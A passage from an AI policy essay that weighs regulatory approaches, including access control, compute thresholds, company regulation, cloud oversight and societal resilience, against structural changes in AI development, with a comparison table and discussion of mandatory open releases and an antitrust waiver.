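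A schedule could help defenders, who would know roughly when an ability would spread. The independent tests might also reveal a danger in time to postpone a release. But the testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards and add better scaffolds.

The proposal also conflicts with the adaptation buffer. The American releases would have to be better than the Chinese models to replace them, and a better release would probably shorten the lag on cyber tasks. Its developer could avoid this only by making the model stronger in general but weaker at hacking, which would be hard for the same reason as with Mythos Preview. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the range of models that are both competitive and safe to publish may be narrow.

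Congress may not agree to the antitrust protection. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether the protection would strengthen the largest developers. Mandatory open releases would partly address that concern, because competitors could build on the published models.

### How each approach copes with structural change

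The ratings in this table are our own judgement. "Works" means that the approach would still do most of what its supporters want, even if it did not prevent all harm.

| Structural change | Access control | Compute thresholds | Company regulation | Cloud oversight | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Weakened: more developers can build equal models | Weakened: dangerous models fall below the line | Weakened: imitators spend too little to qualify | Weakened: smaller runs attract less attention | Works: it doesn't matter who built the model |
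| Non-model gains | Weakened: outsiders can improve open models | Weakened: training totals leave them out | Weakened: outside builders escape | Weakened: only heavy use stands out | Works: defenders can use the same gains |
| Continual learning | Weakened: tests go out of date | Weakened: training has no clear end | Works: duties don't depend on a fixed version | Weakened: providers can't see what a system has learned | Weakened: new abilities are harder to foresee |
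| Low-compute algorithm, once public | Fails: anyone refused can train a system | Fails: training stays far below the line | Fails: small groups never qualify | Fails: home computers are enough | Weakened: there may be little warning |
| Specialised models | Weakened: many are already public | Fails: most need very little compute | Weakened: universities build many of them | Fails: short runs look ordinary | Weakened: new designs may evade DNA screening |
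| Internal use and autonomous action | Fails: there is no customer to refuse | Weakened: they identify models but not misconduct | Works: duties can cover staff and internal systems | Weakened: large developers own data centres | Weakened: outsiders may not know what to prepare for |

Resilience never fails outright in the table, partly because it is only meant to limit the damage from an attack, whereas access control is supposed to prevent the attack. Resilience also has no fixed price. Protecting every hospital and water company could cost far more than supervising a few developers, and most of the people who would pay for it do not build AI.

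Company regulation works best against secret research at a large developer but can do nothing about an unknown group with a few chips. Resilience is more useful against such a group, but only if the defences already exist. A government that can't tell which danger will come first has good reason to fund both. Company regulation can start quickly because developers with billion-dollar budgets are easy to find, while new vaccine factories and safer hospital networks take years to build.
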